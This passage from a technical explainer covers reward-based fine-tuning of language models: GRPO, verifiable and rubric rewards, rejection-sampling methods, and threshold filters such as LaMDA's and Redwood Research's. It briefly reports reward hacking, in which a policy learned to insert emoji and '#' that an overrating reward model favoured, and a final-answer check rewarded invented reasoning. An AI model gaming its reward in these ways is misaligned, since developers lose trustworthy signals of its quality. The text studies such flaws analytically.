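| 11, 12, 13, 16 | 13 | 1.87 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 2, 4, 6, 12 | 6 | 3.74 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.05 | 2.02 | 0.0187 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |

Adding a constant, such as 10, to all four scores for a prompt does not change the GRPO update, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. GRPO therefore suits a reward model trained on preference pairs, whose scores are comparable only within a prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* cites this as an advantage. But if all four answers are bad, GRPO still makes the least bad one more likely, because it only compares the answers with each other.

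The last two rows show that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of removing the scale of the scores, so a group with nearly identical scores produces the same advantages as a group with large differences. A gap of 0.03 may be only noise in the reward model, but GRPO will train on it as strongly as on a gap of 3. The division also changes the effect of the KL penalty. On a prompt where the scores have standard deviation s, GRPO acts roughly as if the penalty on the original scores were β · s, so the penalty is effectively weakest on prompts where the reward model barely distinguishes the answers.

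The rest of the objective resembles PPO:

average over answers and tokens of min( ρ · Â_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_i ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO subtracts it in the objective, which keeps the penalty out of the comparison between answers. For each token, GRPO estimates the KL as q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimate is never negative and is zero only if the two probabilities match. If a token is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, q is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19.

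The original objective also averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers. Each token in a bad 1,000-token answer is therefore penalized one tenth as much as each token in an equally bad 100-token answer, so training does little to discourage long, bad answers.

GRPO has no value function, which saves the memory of one large model, but it needs more answers per prompt than PPO usually does, as Lambert notes, because it estimates the usual reward only from the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a β of 0.04, on about 144,000 mathematics questions. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These were strong results for a model of that size in early 2024.

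The improvement came from a change in how often the model gave answers it could already produce, which fits the view of reinforcement learning as reweighting. When the model answered each question many times, its most common answer was correct more often after training, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer did not rise.

GRPO can also use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. GRPO normalizes these scores across all the steps in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that token's step onward. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments, this worked better than a single score at the end. *DeepSeekMath* also tried retraining the reward model on answers from the improved policy, mixed with 10% of the older data, and then continuing to train the policy with the new scores. The first round brought a clear gain and the second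 a smaller one.

### Rewards from programs

*DeepSeekMath* still used a learned reward model, although that model's training labels came from checking answers. Later work dropped the learned model and used the check itself as the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual form of this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains the model on that reward.

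With such rewards, the advantages depend only on how many answers in the group pass. If 2 out of 16 pass, those two each have an advantage of 2.65 and the other 14 each have −0.38. If 14 pass, each success has an advantage of 0.38 and each failure has −2.65. GRPO thus weights each answer with the rarer outcome more heavily. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This is an extreme case of a more general link between the spread of scores and the speed of learning.

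When a program scores the answers, drift in the policy's writing away from the reference model's does not by itself make the scores less reliable. This weakens one reason for a KL penalty, and some training recipes omit it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, trains models to use tools in mathematics with a rule-based verifier and no KL penalty. If developers keep the penalty with a small β, the optimal policy's output is close to that of a threshold filter, because all passing answers earn the same reward.

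Automatic checks are used mainly for mathematics and code, because known answers and unit tests are plentiful there. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the signal is still narrow, because a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

### Rewards from judges and rubrics

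For requests that no program can check, a generative judge, which is another language model, can rate each answer, say from 1 to 10, and the rating is used as the reward. The reward then depends on the judge's preferences and the flaws it fails to notice, instead of on the annotators' preferences. A more recent option is to give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt.

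Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this on medical and scientific questions. A strong language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote a rubric from it, with about seven or eight items on average. Each item was essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model then judged whether an answer met each item, and the reward was

r(x, y) = (sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights).

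The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoided pitfalls. A verifiable reward is the special case with one item.

One of the questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. A formula gives 780 units for full correction, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 in the first four hours, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric's seven items have a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780 units would meet one essential and one important item, for a reward of 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. An answer that states only the safe dose would meet one essential item, for a reward of 0.19. A weighted sum can therefore rank a dangerous answer above a safe one, even though the rubric makes the criteria visible.

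The experiments gave some support to this concern, since showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10 worked better than adding up the items. Gunjal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models by GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt, and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one comparison, training on ratings made without a rubric led to a score of 23.9%. Ratings made with a reference answer in view led to 31.7%, and ratings guided by a rubric based on the reference answer led to 35.9%. Rubrics written by physicians did no better, at 34.8%. Rubrics written without a reference answer reached 32.0%, about the same as using the reference answer directly. Much of the benefit therefore came from the expert knowledge in the reference answers, and the rubric format added a few points. HealthBench also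 favours rubrics somewhat, because it scores answers by rubric.

Training can combine programs and rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that used verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone. Other work in the survey adds rubrics to mathematics problems to penalize faulty reasoning steps that checking the final answer would miss.

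### Rubrics compared with preference models

Gunjal and colleagues compare rubrics with other ways of using a judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with scalar reward models. A 72-billion-parameter language model writes a checklist of weighted items for each of 130,000 user requests. The same model then grades two answers to each request, item by item, with help from small programs for items such as "contains the letter R at least three times". The answer with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one, and a 7-billion-parameter model trains on the resulting pairs. For comparison, two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, choose the preferred answers instead, as does the 72-billion-parameter model without a checklist.

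The first three columns below come from tests of how well a model follows explicit constraints. The last two are win rates against GPT-4 models on general requests. All numbers are percentages.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
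| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved the model on all five tests, and it did best on the three about constraints. The same large model did worse on every test when it judged without a checklist, so the gain did not come from the judge's size alone. But the paper's title is too strong, because Skywork beat the checklist slightly on Arena-Hard and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, the two tests closest to ordinary chat.

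When asked for a sentence with the word "dense", the model wrote two good ones about a forest. Skywork scored one 33.1 and the other 8.0, while their checklist scores were almost equal. Training on Skywork's choice teaches the model a preference about style, which is useful if people share it but distracts from the goal of following instructions, if that is what the training is for. But Skywork was more accurate than the checklists at predicting which of two answers was safer, scoring 93.0% against 71.4% on the safety part of a standard test.

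The experiment used direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed set of pairs. The policy never generated new answers in response to the scores, so the results don't show which scorer would remain more reliable over a long run of PPO or GRPO. The medical experiment used GRPO but had no trained preference model. Together, the two experiments are good evidence for using rubrics when a request has clear requirements, but they don't settle which scorer works better in online reinforcement learning.

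Learned preference models remain the natural choice for matching people's taste when nobody can list the requirements in advance, as in tone, style and general conversation. They also take much less compute to run. A reward model scores an answer in one pass, while the checklist judge rated each item 25 times and averaged the ratings. Grading the 130,000 pairs with the judge took about four days on eight H100 processors, or roughly ten seconds of processor time per answer. Cutting the ratings from 25 to 5 saved more than half of that time and kept most of the benefit, but the resulting models followed the harder constraints less reliably.

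## How are the best-scoring answers turned into training data?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the reward model only to choose training examples, then trains the policy on them with ordinary SFT. It needs no advantages, clipping or value function, and scoring finishes before the policy's weights change.

Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, divides the procedure into four steps. Developers choose a set of prompts, often the ones from an earlier SFT stage, although reusing them can cause overfitting. The policy writes N answers to each prompt. The reward model scores all the answers, and a selection rule decides which to keep. SFT then trains the policy to maximize

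sum of log π(y | x) over the selected answers.

Developers can repeat the procedure with new answers from the updated policy. They can run it right after the first SFT stage or after reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning model R1. Lambert describes the method as widely used but poorly documented, with no standard implementation.

Repeating the procedure can take far fewer draws than getting the same improvement in one round. If SFT copied the selected answers perfectly, a policy trained on the best of 10 answers would produce answers that match the best of 10 from the original policy. The best of 10 answers from the new policy would then match the best of 100 from the original, and a third round would match the best of 1,000, with only 30 draws per prompt in total. In practice, SFT falls short of this because it copies imperfectly and has to generalize to prompts outside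 the training set.

### Number of answers, temperature and duplicates

Reward-ranked fine-tuning, the method in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), fine-tunes a model on the best-scoring answer to each prompt and repeats the procedure until the average score stops rising. Dong, Xiong and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using conversations from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's average score rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with 8 answers per prompt, to 2.25 with 16 and to 2.33 with 32.

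Quadrupling the number of answers from 8 to 32 therefore added only 0.15. Training with 32 answers also needed fewer rounds (10 to 12, compared with 15 to 18 for 8 answers), which offset some of the extra time. In a similar set of runs, the total time rose only from 5 hours to 7. An example in NVIDIA's documentation draws 8 answers per prompt and keeps 1.

The answers also have to differ, or there is nothing to choose between. Developers control this with the temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the policy's most likely tokens even more likely, and one above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. Lambert suggests values between 0.7 and 1.0. The table shows Dong and colleagues' results, with variety measured as the average share of distinct words in 100-word stretches of text. The starting model's variety was 0.597.

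| Temperature | Answers per prompt | Score of the first selected answers | Score of the final policy | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.20 | 0.581 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 0.588 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.14 | 0.605 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 0.611 |

A low temperature produced much better training data in the first round but only a slightly better policy, which wrote less varied text than the starting model. A temperature of 1.0 with 32 answers gave a higher score and more variety. Dong and colleagues warn against raising the temperature much further because the model may produce random symbols.

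Duplicates matter most when a selection rule keeps several answers per prompt, because three near-copies of one answer triple its weight in SFT. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built three checks for duplicates into CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data. The first removes exact copies, and the second removes texts that share most of their three-character fragments. The third compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It also keeps a record of answers from earlier runs, so a later round can't add them again.

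### Selection rules

Lambert illustrates the choice of selection rule with five prompts and four answers each. The last two columns list the scores each rule keeps.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Best per prompt | Top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
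| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

Both rules keep five answers. The overall ranking raises their average score from 0.76 to 0.78 by keeping a second answer to prompt 3 instead of one to prompt 5. Lambert warns that this ranking can favour easy prompts. If prompt 5 is hard, the training data loses an example of the kind that may improve the policy most.

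The overall ranking also places an answer scoring 0.7 on prompt 3 above one scoring 0.6 on prompt 5, but preference training doesn't guarantee that the first answer is better. Adding 0.3 to all four scores for prompt 5 would fit the preference data equally well. The best answer to each prompt would stay the same, but the top five overall would now include two answers to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1. A fixed cutoff has the same problem. Keeping every answer that scores at least 0.7 selects the same five answers as the overall ranking before the change, but eight after it, including three for prompt 5.

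Dong and colleagues call comparisons across prompts "meaningless" for this kind of reward model, and they mainly use the best answer to each prompt. They also added noise to the scores and shifted them up or down for a fifth of the prompts. RAFT still performed well, because the shift applied equally to all answers to a prompt. PPO, which drew one answer per prompt, learned more slowly and ended with a lower true score.

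Liu and colleagues compared the best-per-prompt rule with a fixed cutoff in their work on statistical rejection sampling. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model for one round on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. For the cutoff, they rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and kept answers above 0.7, following a method called ReST. A language model then compared each fine-tuned model's answers with reference texts. Models trained on the best answer per prompt won 54% of the comparisons on summaries and 25% on dialogue, while those trained with the cutoff won 34% and 16%.

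Differences between prompts may explain part of that gap. Each score measured how likely an answer was to beat one randomly drawn answer to the same prompt, so answers scored lower when the random answer was strong. The cutoff may also have let in more mediocre answers, and ReST normally runs for several rounds.

Cutoffs make more sense with a verifiable reward, because a pass means the same thing on every prompt. But keeping every correct answer can still favor easy problems. If the policy solves one problem in 14 of 16 attempts and another in only one, the first gets 14 times as many training examples as the second, and a problem it never solves gets none.

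### From WebGPT to Llama 2

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) showed how much selection can achieve without training on the selected answers. OpenAI taught GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web in a text-based browser. The model first imitated about 6,000 human demonstrations. A reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons then picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question. This was best-of-n, though Nakano and colleagues call it rejection sampling.

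People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. When the same model was trained with PPO, they preferred its answers to the original single answers only 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-n brought no significant further benefit. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

Fine-tuning on the selected answers would avoid the need for 64 attempts per question, but it might lose some of the benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-n did well partly because the system could visit many more websites and judge afterwards what it had found. A policy that makes one attempt can't compare the results of 64 searches, even if it learns to search better.

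RAFT trains on the selected answers. In the main experiment of Dong and colleagues, each round used 2,048 prompts with 32 answers each. The final policy reached an average score of 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO, and predicted the dataset's preferred answers slightly better. People compared the two policies on 100 prompts and preferred RAFT on 66, PPO on 14 and neither on 20. When PPO was trained with a weaker KL penalty, they preferred RAFT on 44 and PPO on 32.

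The comparison is somewhat biased toward RAFT. PPO ran out of memory on the available processors, so Dong and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights with PPO but the whole model with RAFT. Still, RAFT's lower memory use is itself a reason to use it. Its steps run separately, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, while PPO needs four.

The separation also lets developers inspect the training data before using it. In an early version of the experiment, the reward model scored answers with emoji and the "#" sign too highly, and the policy began inserting these symbols at random. Dong and colleagues noticed that the selected answers were becoming less varied, and they cleaned or deleted the affected ones.

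Another advantage is that one model can train on answers written by another. Dong and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a starting score of −1.23. Training on its own best answers raised its score to 0.21, while training on the best answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised it to 0.74.

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used this approach. In each round, the latest version of the 70-billion-parameter model generated K answers to every prompt, and Meta kept the one that the best available reward model scored highest. The smaller models generated no candidates and were trained on the larger model's selected answers. Meta also collected new human comparisons between rounds, because reward models can quickly become less accurate as the policy's answers change.

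Meta plotted the best and median scores among up to 100 answers per prompt to see how much selection could gain. The best score kept rising as the number of answers grew, while the median stayed flat. The best sampling temperature changed during training, so Meta had to keep adjusting it. For a version that had already been through RLHF, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers.

In the early rounds, each version of the model trained only on answers from the version immediately before it. Average performance kept improving, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Later rounds added the best answers from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues report that this solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures.

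The paper doesn't establish what caused the forgetting. Perhaps too few of the answers selected from the second version contained good rhymes. Each new version was trained from the base model again, so the skill could not carry over through the previous version's weights. Choosing the best answer to every prompt doesn't ensure that every skill appears in the training data.

Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until the fourth version. After that, it ran PPO on the resulting model before drawing the next set of answers. Touvron and colleagues say the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling compares many answers to each prompt from one fixed policy, while PPO draws one answer per prompt but updates the policy after every batch. The difference shrinks over repeated rounds.

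### What training on the winners leaves out

SFT on the best answer doesn't use the other answers' scores. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6 on one prompt, and 5.0, 5.5, 5.9 and 6.0 on another. For both prompts, SFT trains only on the answer that scored 6. GRPO would give the second-best answer an advantage of 0 on the first prompt and 0.76 on the second, where it was nearly as good as the best. GRPO would also directly lower the worst answer's probability. SFT lowers it only because the probabilities must add up to 1, and this can also lower the probability of good answers that weren't selected.

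Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much this matters on mathematics problems. A program marked each answer right or wrong, and every method used prompts from the same dataset. RAFT trained only on correct answers, and RAFT++ added PPO's probability ratio and clipping to this. Reinforce, a simple form of reinforcement learning, gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. The table shows average accuracy in percent on three sets of problems.

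| Method | Answers used | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | Correct and wrong | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Correct and wrong | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Correct and wrong | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Training on wrong answers as well as correct ones improved results surprisingly little. RAFT++, which uses only the correct answers, came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 points on the smaller one, and it beat PPO on both. Xiong and colleagues suggest that marking a whole answer wrong may be too coarse a signal, since much of its reasoning may be sound.

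Xiong and colleagues also found that training on prompts where every answer was wrong could do serious harm. GRPO learns nothing from such prompts, which accounted for most of its lead over Reinforce. When they changed Reinforce to skip prompts with only correct or only wrong answers, it reached 56.4% and 28.5%. RAFT also avoids the harmful prompts if it keeps only correct answers. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) also presents RAFT as an alternative to traditional reinforcement learning.

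The main drawback of using only correct answers appeared later in training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, fell quickly. The policy then explored fewer alternatives, and GRPO overtook RAFT++.

Sampling only a few answers per prompt can cause this narrowing. If a policy uses an unusual but correct method 10% of the time, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of four sampled answers will use it. SFT on those answers then makes the method even less likely to appear in the next round. With a learned reward model, always keeping the highest-scoring answer can narrow the policy further, because it discards the other answers even when several are nearly as good.

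These experiments used a program to score the answers, so the small gap between RAFT++ and GRPO may not carry over to learned reward models. A pass-or-fail check gives every correct answer the same score, so selecting the correct answers doesn't discard any ranking among them.

### Statistical rejection sampling and preference pairs

Statistical rejection sampling uses a parameter, β, to balance an answer's score against closeness to the reference model. At a β of 0, it always selects the highest-scoring answers. Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 when selecting 8 of 64 answers. The value of 0.5 worked best, even when the reward model used for selection also scored the final policy.

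Statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) also uses the worse answers. It pairs the selected answers, has the reward model label the better one in each pair, and trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a similar loss.

DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. It takes the formula that expresses the score through the RL optimum and substitutes it into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the term that depends only on the prompt cancels:

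loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β · log( π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) ),

where y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. Minimizing the loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

Liu and colleagues compared several sources of training data. The table shows the percentage of the trained policy's answers that a language model rated above the reference texts.

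| Training data | Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer to each prompt | SFT | 53.8 | 25.0 |
| Original human preference pairs | DPO | 67.7 | 24.0 |
| Random answers, paired by the reward model | DPO | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| Answers from statistical rejection sampling, paired by the reward model | DPO | 71.9 | 41.0 |

Training on pairs mattered more than the choice of answers. On dialogue, replacing SFT on the best answers with training on pairs of random answers added 15 points, and statistical rejection sampling added only 1.4 more. Human raters saw a larger benefit from selecting the answers. Among the three DPO policies, they preferred the one trained with statistical rejection sampling on 48% of summaries and 31% of dialogue prompts, compared with 10% and 22% for the one trained on random answers. Pairing all 64 random answers worked no better than pairing 8,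 according to the language-model judge, so the benefit did not come simply from considering more answers.

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, select pairs directly. They draw 16 answers per prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and keep a pair if

σ( (higher score − lower score) / τ ) > η.

Here η is the threshold and τ sets the scale of the score gap. With τ = 1 and η = 0.85, the gap has to exceed 1.73. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't affect this rule, though it would affect a cutoff on the scores themselves. The rule still depends on the scale of the scores, and it takes more pairs from prompts where the scores differ widely.

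The rule kept 32,640 pairs from 10,300 prompts about helpfulness, about 3% of the possible pairs. Khaki and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them and compared the result with other methods that used the same prompts and reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers on two benchmarks. MT-Bench uses a grade from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval uses a win rate against an older OpenAI model, with a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

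| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| SFT on the best answers | 4.84 | 60.2 |
| PPO | 5.22 | 69.2 |
| DPO, best answer against a random one | 5.07 | 70.0 |
| DPO, best answer against the worst | 5.34 | 72.5 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 5.49 | 74.2 |

SFT on the best answers brought no improvement, while DPO used the same best answers and raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points. The difference must come from the losing answers and the loss function that uses them. But the result depends on the prompts. On questions from the WebGPT dataset, SFT on the best answers raised the win rate to 71.0%, close to RS-DPO's 74.9%.

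A lower threshold gives more training data but admits pairs of answers that are similar in quality. On the helpfulness prompts, lowering the threshold η to 0.80 nearly doubled the number of pairs and raised the win rate to 79.7%, although the MT-Bench grade fell. On the WebGPT questions, the same change lowered the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. Khaki and colleagues suggest that training may not have converged on the larger set and that the pairs were less informative.

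### The random-selection control

A policy that improves after SFT on its best answers has not necessarily benefited from the reward model. Training on its own answers can change it even if nobody selects them. At a temperature of 1, unselected answers should on average leave the policy where it was, because the average direction of the update is zero:

Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

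However, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 makes the policy's most likely tokens even more likely, and training on those answers builds this shift into the policy itself. This could raise accuracy on mathematics problems where the policy's most common answer is usually right, even without a reward model.

Lambert provides code for a control that separates the effect of selecting answers from the effect of training on the policy's own answers at all. It uses GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The policy generates a set of answers, and the reward model scores them. One run trains on the best answer to each prompt, and a matching run trains on a random answer to each prompt. A second pair of runs compares the highest-scoring answers across all prompts with the same number of random answers. If accuracy rose from 60% to 66% with the best answers and to 63% with random ones, selection would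 account for only 3 of the 6 points. If selected answers do no better than random ones, the reward model is not providing a useful signal on those problems.

The per-prompt comparison better isolates the effect of answer quality because both runs train on the same prompts. Selecting the top answers overall also changes which prompts appear in the data, so its advantage over random selection could come from better answers or from a different mix of prompts.

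Liu and colleagues compared random answers with selected ones and found that selection helps, but the reward model labelled the pairs in both cases, so the comparison doesn't measure the reward model's full contribution. Khaki and colleagues changed only the reward model. On the WebGPT questions, SFT on answers chosen by a reward model trained on several preference datasets reached a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.2% for a reward model trained on one. The difference is about the size of the standard error.

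The large gains from RAFT in the 2025 mathematics experiments are measured from the starting model, so they also include any effect of training on the policy's own answers. A control trained on randomly chosen answers is just as important when there is no gain. On the helpfulness prompts, SFT on the best answers left the AlpacaEval win rate unchanged at 60.2%. The reward model's choices may have been no better than random, or they may have been better and offset harm from the extra fine-tuning.

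## How does a minimum score trigger a new answer?

Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a threshold filter scores answers while the user waits, so each rejection costs time as well as computation.

### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. The policy writes an answer to the prompt.
2. The scorer reads the prompt and the answer and returns a score.
3. If the score reaches the minimum, the system releases the answer and stops.
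4. If it doesn't, the system goes back to step 1, unless it has used up its tries.
5. When the tries run out, the system turns to a fallback, such as the best answer so far, a refusal or a human.

The policy has to sample with some randomness. At a temperature of 0 it would write much the same answer every time, so every retry would fail for the same reason.

Suppose the minimum is 1.0, the cap is eight tries, and the prompt is the question about the sky. The policy first writes the sea answer (−1.0), then the vague one (0.5), then the scattering one (2.0). The loop rejects the first two, releases the third and stops. Best-of-8 would draw five more answers and might find one that scores 2.6. But if all eight scored below 1.0, best-of-8 would still return the highest-scoring one, while the loop would detect that none had reached the minimum and could do something else.

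### The cost of a cap

If a share p of the policy's answers to a prompt pass, and the cap is K tries, then

chance that no try passes = (1 − p)^K,

mean number of draws = ( 1 − (1 − p)^K ) / p.

The second formula adds up the chances that the loop reaches its first try, its second, and so on up to K. With a cap of eight:

| Acceptance rate | Prompts with no accepted answer | Mean draws |
|---|---|---|
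| 0.50 | 0.4% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 3.6 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 7.7 |
| Best-of-8, for comparison | Returns an answer every time | 8 |

With a cap of 8 tries and an acceptance rate of 0.25, the loop uses fewer than half as many draws as best-of-8 on average and fails on one prompt in ten. At an acceptance rate of 0.01, it uses nearly as many draws as best-of-8 and usually finds no acceptable answer. Raising the cap to 16 tries reduces the failure rate to 1% in the first case, but the second case would need 230 tries to get it below 10%.

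An operator who knows only the average acceptance rate can greatly underestimate how many prompts fail. Suppose the system draws up to eight answers per prompt, and the acceptance rate is 0.49 for half of the prompts and 0.01 for the other half. The average is 0.25. If every prompt had that rate, 10% of prompts would end without an accepted answer, and the mean would be 3.6 draws per prompt. With the split, 46% end without one, and the mean is 4.9 draws.

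Drawing several answers at once shortens the wait. With up to two rounds of four answers and an acceptance rate of 0.25, the loop averages 1.3 rounds, compared with 3.6 tries when it draws answers one at a time. But it draws an average of 5.3 answers instead of 3.6, because it often draws more than it needs.

### Fallbacks

If none of eight attempts meets the minimum score, the system can release the best answer so far. The user then always gets an answer, but it may score below the minimum. On prompts with an acceptance rate of 0.01, this would happen 92% of the time. This procedure is best-of-8 sampling that stops early if an answer meets the minimum.

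A refusal keeps the guarantee and takes almost no computation to produce. *DIESEL* (2024) applies the idea to single tokens. It scores the safety of each candidate for the next token, and if all of them score below a threshold, it stops generating and returns a refusal.

Handing the case to a person also keeps bad answers from going out automatically, at a price. Agaram Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration*, express the expected cost of a query as

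(cost of a model call × mean number of calls) + (cost of a human review × share of queries that need one).

If a call costs one cent and a review costs five dollars, a cap of eight tries at an acceptance rate of 0.25 leads to average costs of 3.6 cents for calls and 50 cents for reviews. Doubling the cap to 16 raises the cost of calls to 4 cents and cuts the cost of reviews to 5 cents. At an acceptance rate of 0.01, doubling the cap only lowers the total from about $4.69 to $4.41. Extra tries are therefore good value when the fallback is expensive and the policy can often write something acceptable, but poor value when it rarely can.

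### LaMDA

Google's dialogue model LaMDA used a learned minimum before ChatGPT existed. As *LaMDA* (2022) describes, the system wrote several candidate replies, dropped those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

The system filtered a batch of replies by safety score, then ranked the rest and sent the user the highest-ranked one. Because the safety filter came first, a witty reply could not make up for a low safety score. The system did not go back to generate more replies.

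The same model wrote the replies and scored them. Google fine-tuned it on texts that each contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality and then a rating, so it could score a reply by predicting the rating. Since it had already processed the conversation and the reply, scoring required it to process only a few more tokens.

Crowdworkers produced the safety labels by judging single replies against a list of safety objectives. A reply counted as safe if at least two of three workers found no violation of each objective. A fixed threshold makes more sense for a score trained on these labels than for one trained on preference pairs, because the safety labels mark each reply as acceptable or not.

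*LaMDA* reports large gains in safety and quality over the pretrained model but doesn't measure how much the filter contributed. The improved version combined the filter, the ranking, and further training on 800,000 turns of dialogue that the same scorers had selected from 2.5 million.

### Redwood Research's story filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured a filter's effect much more directly. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system designed to read three sentences of a story and add a fourth in which no character is injured. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on fan fiction wrote the candidate sentences. A much smaller classifier estimated the probability that each one introduced an injury, and the system kept generating candidates until one scored below the cutoff, for up to 100 tries.

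The filter rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. Ziegler and colleagues chose this very strict cutoff by lowering it as far as they could before human raters clearly began to prefer the unfiltered text.

Human labelers found injuries in 2,447 of 100,033 continuations of random story excerpts, and the final classifier accepted 2 of those 2,447. This reduced the injury rate from one in 41 continuations to about one in 37,000 accepted continuations, although with only two failures observed, the true rate could be three times as high. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

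Filtering hardly reduced quality. In comparisons on 5,000 prompts, raters preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A prompt counted as a loss if the system found no acceptable sentence in 100 tries. A story can continue in many harmless ways, so discarding a quarter of them has little effect on quality. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to this and leave open whether it would hold for other open-ended tasks.

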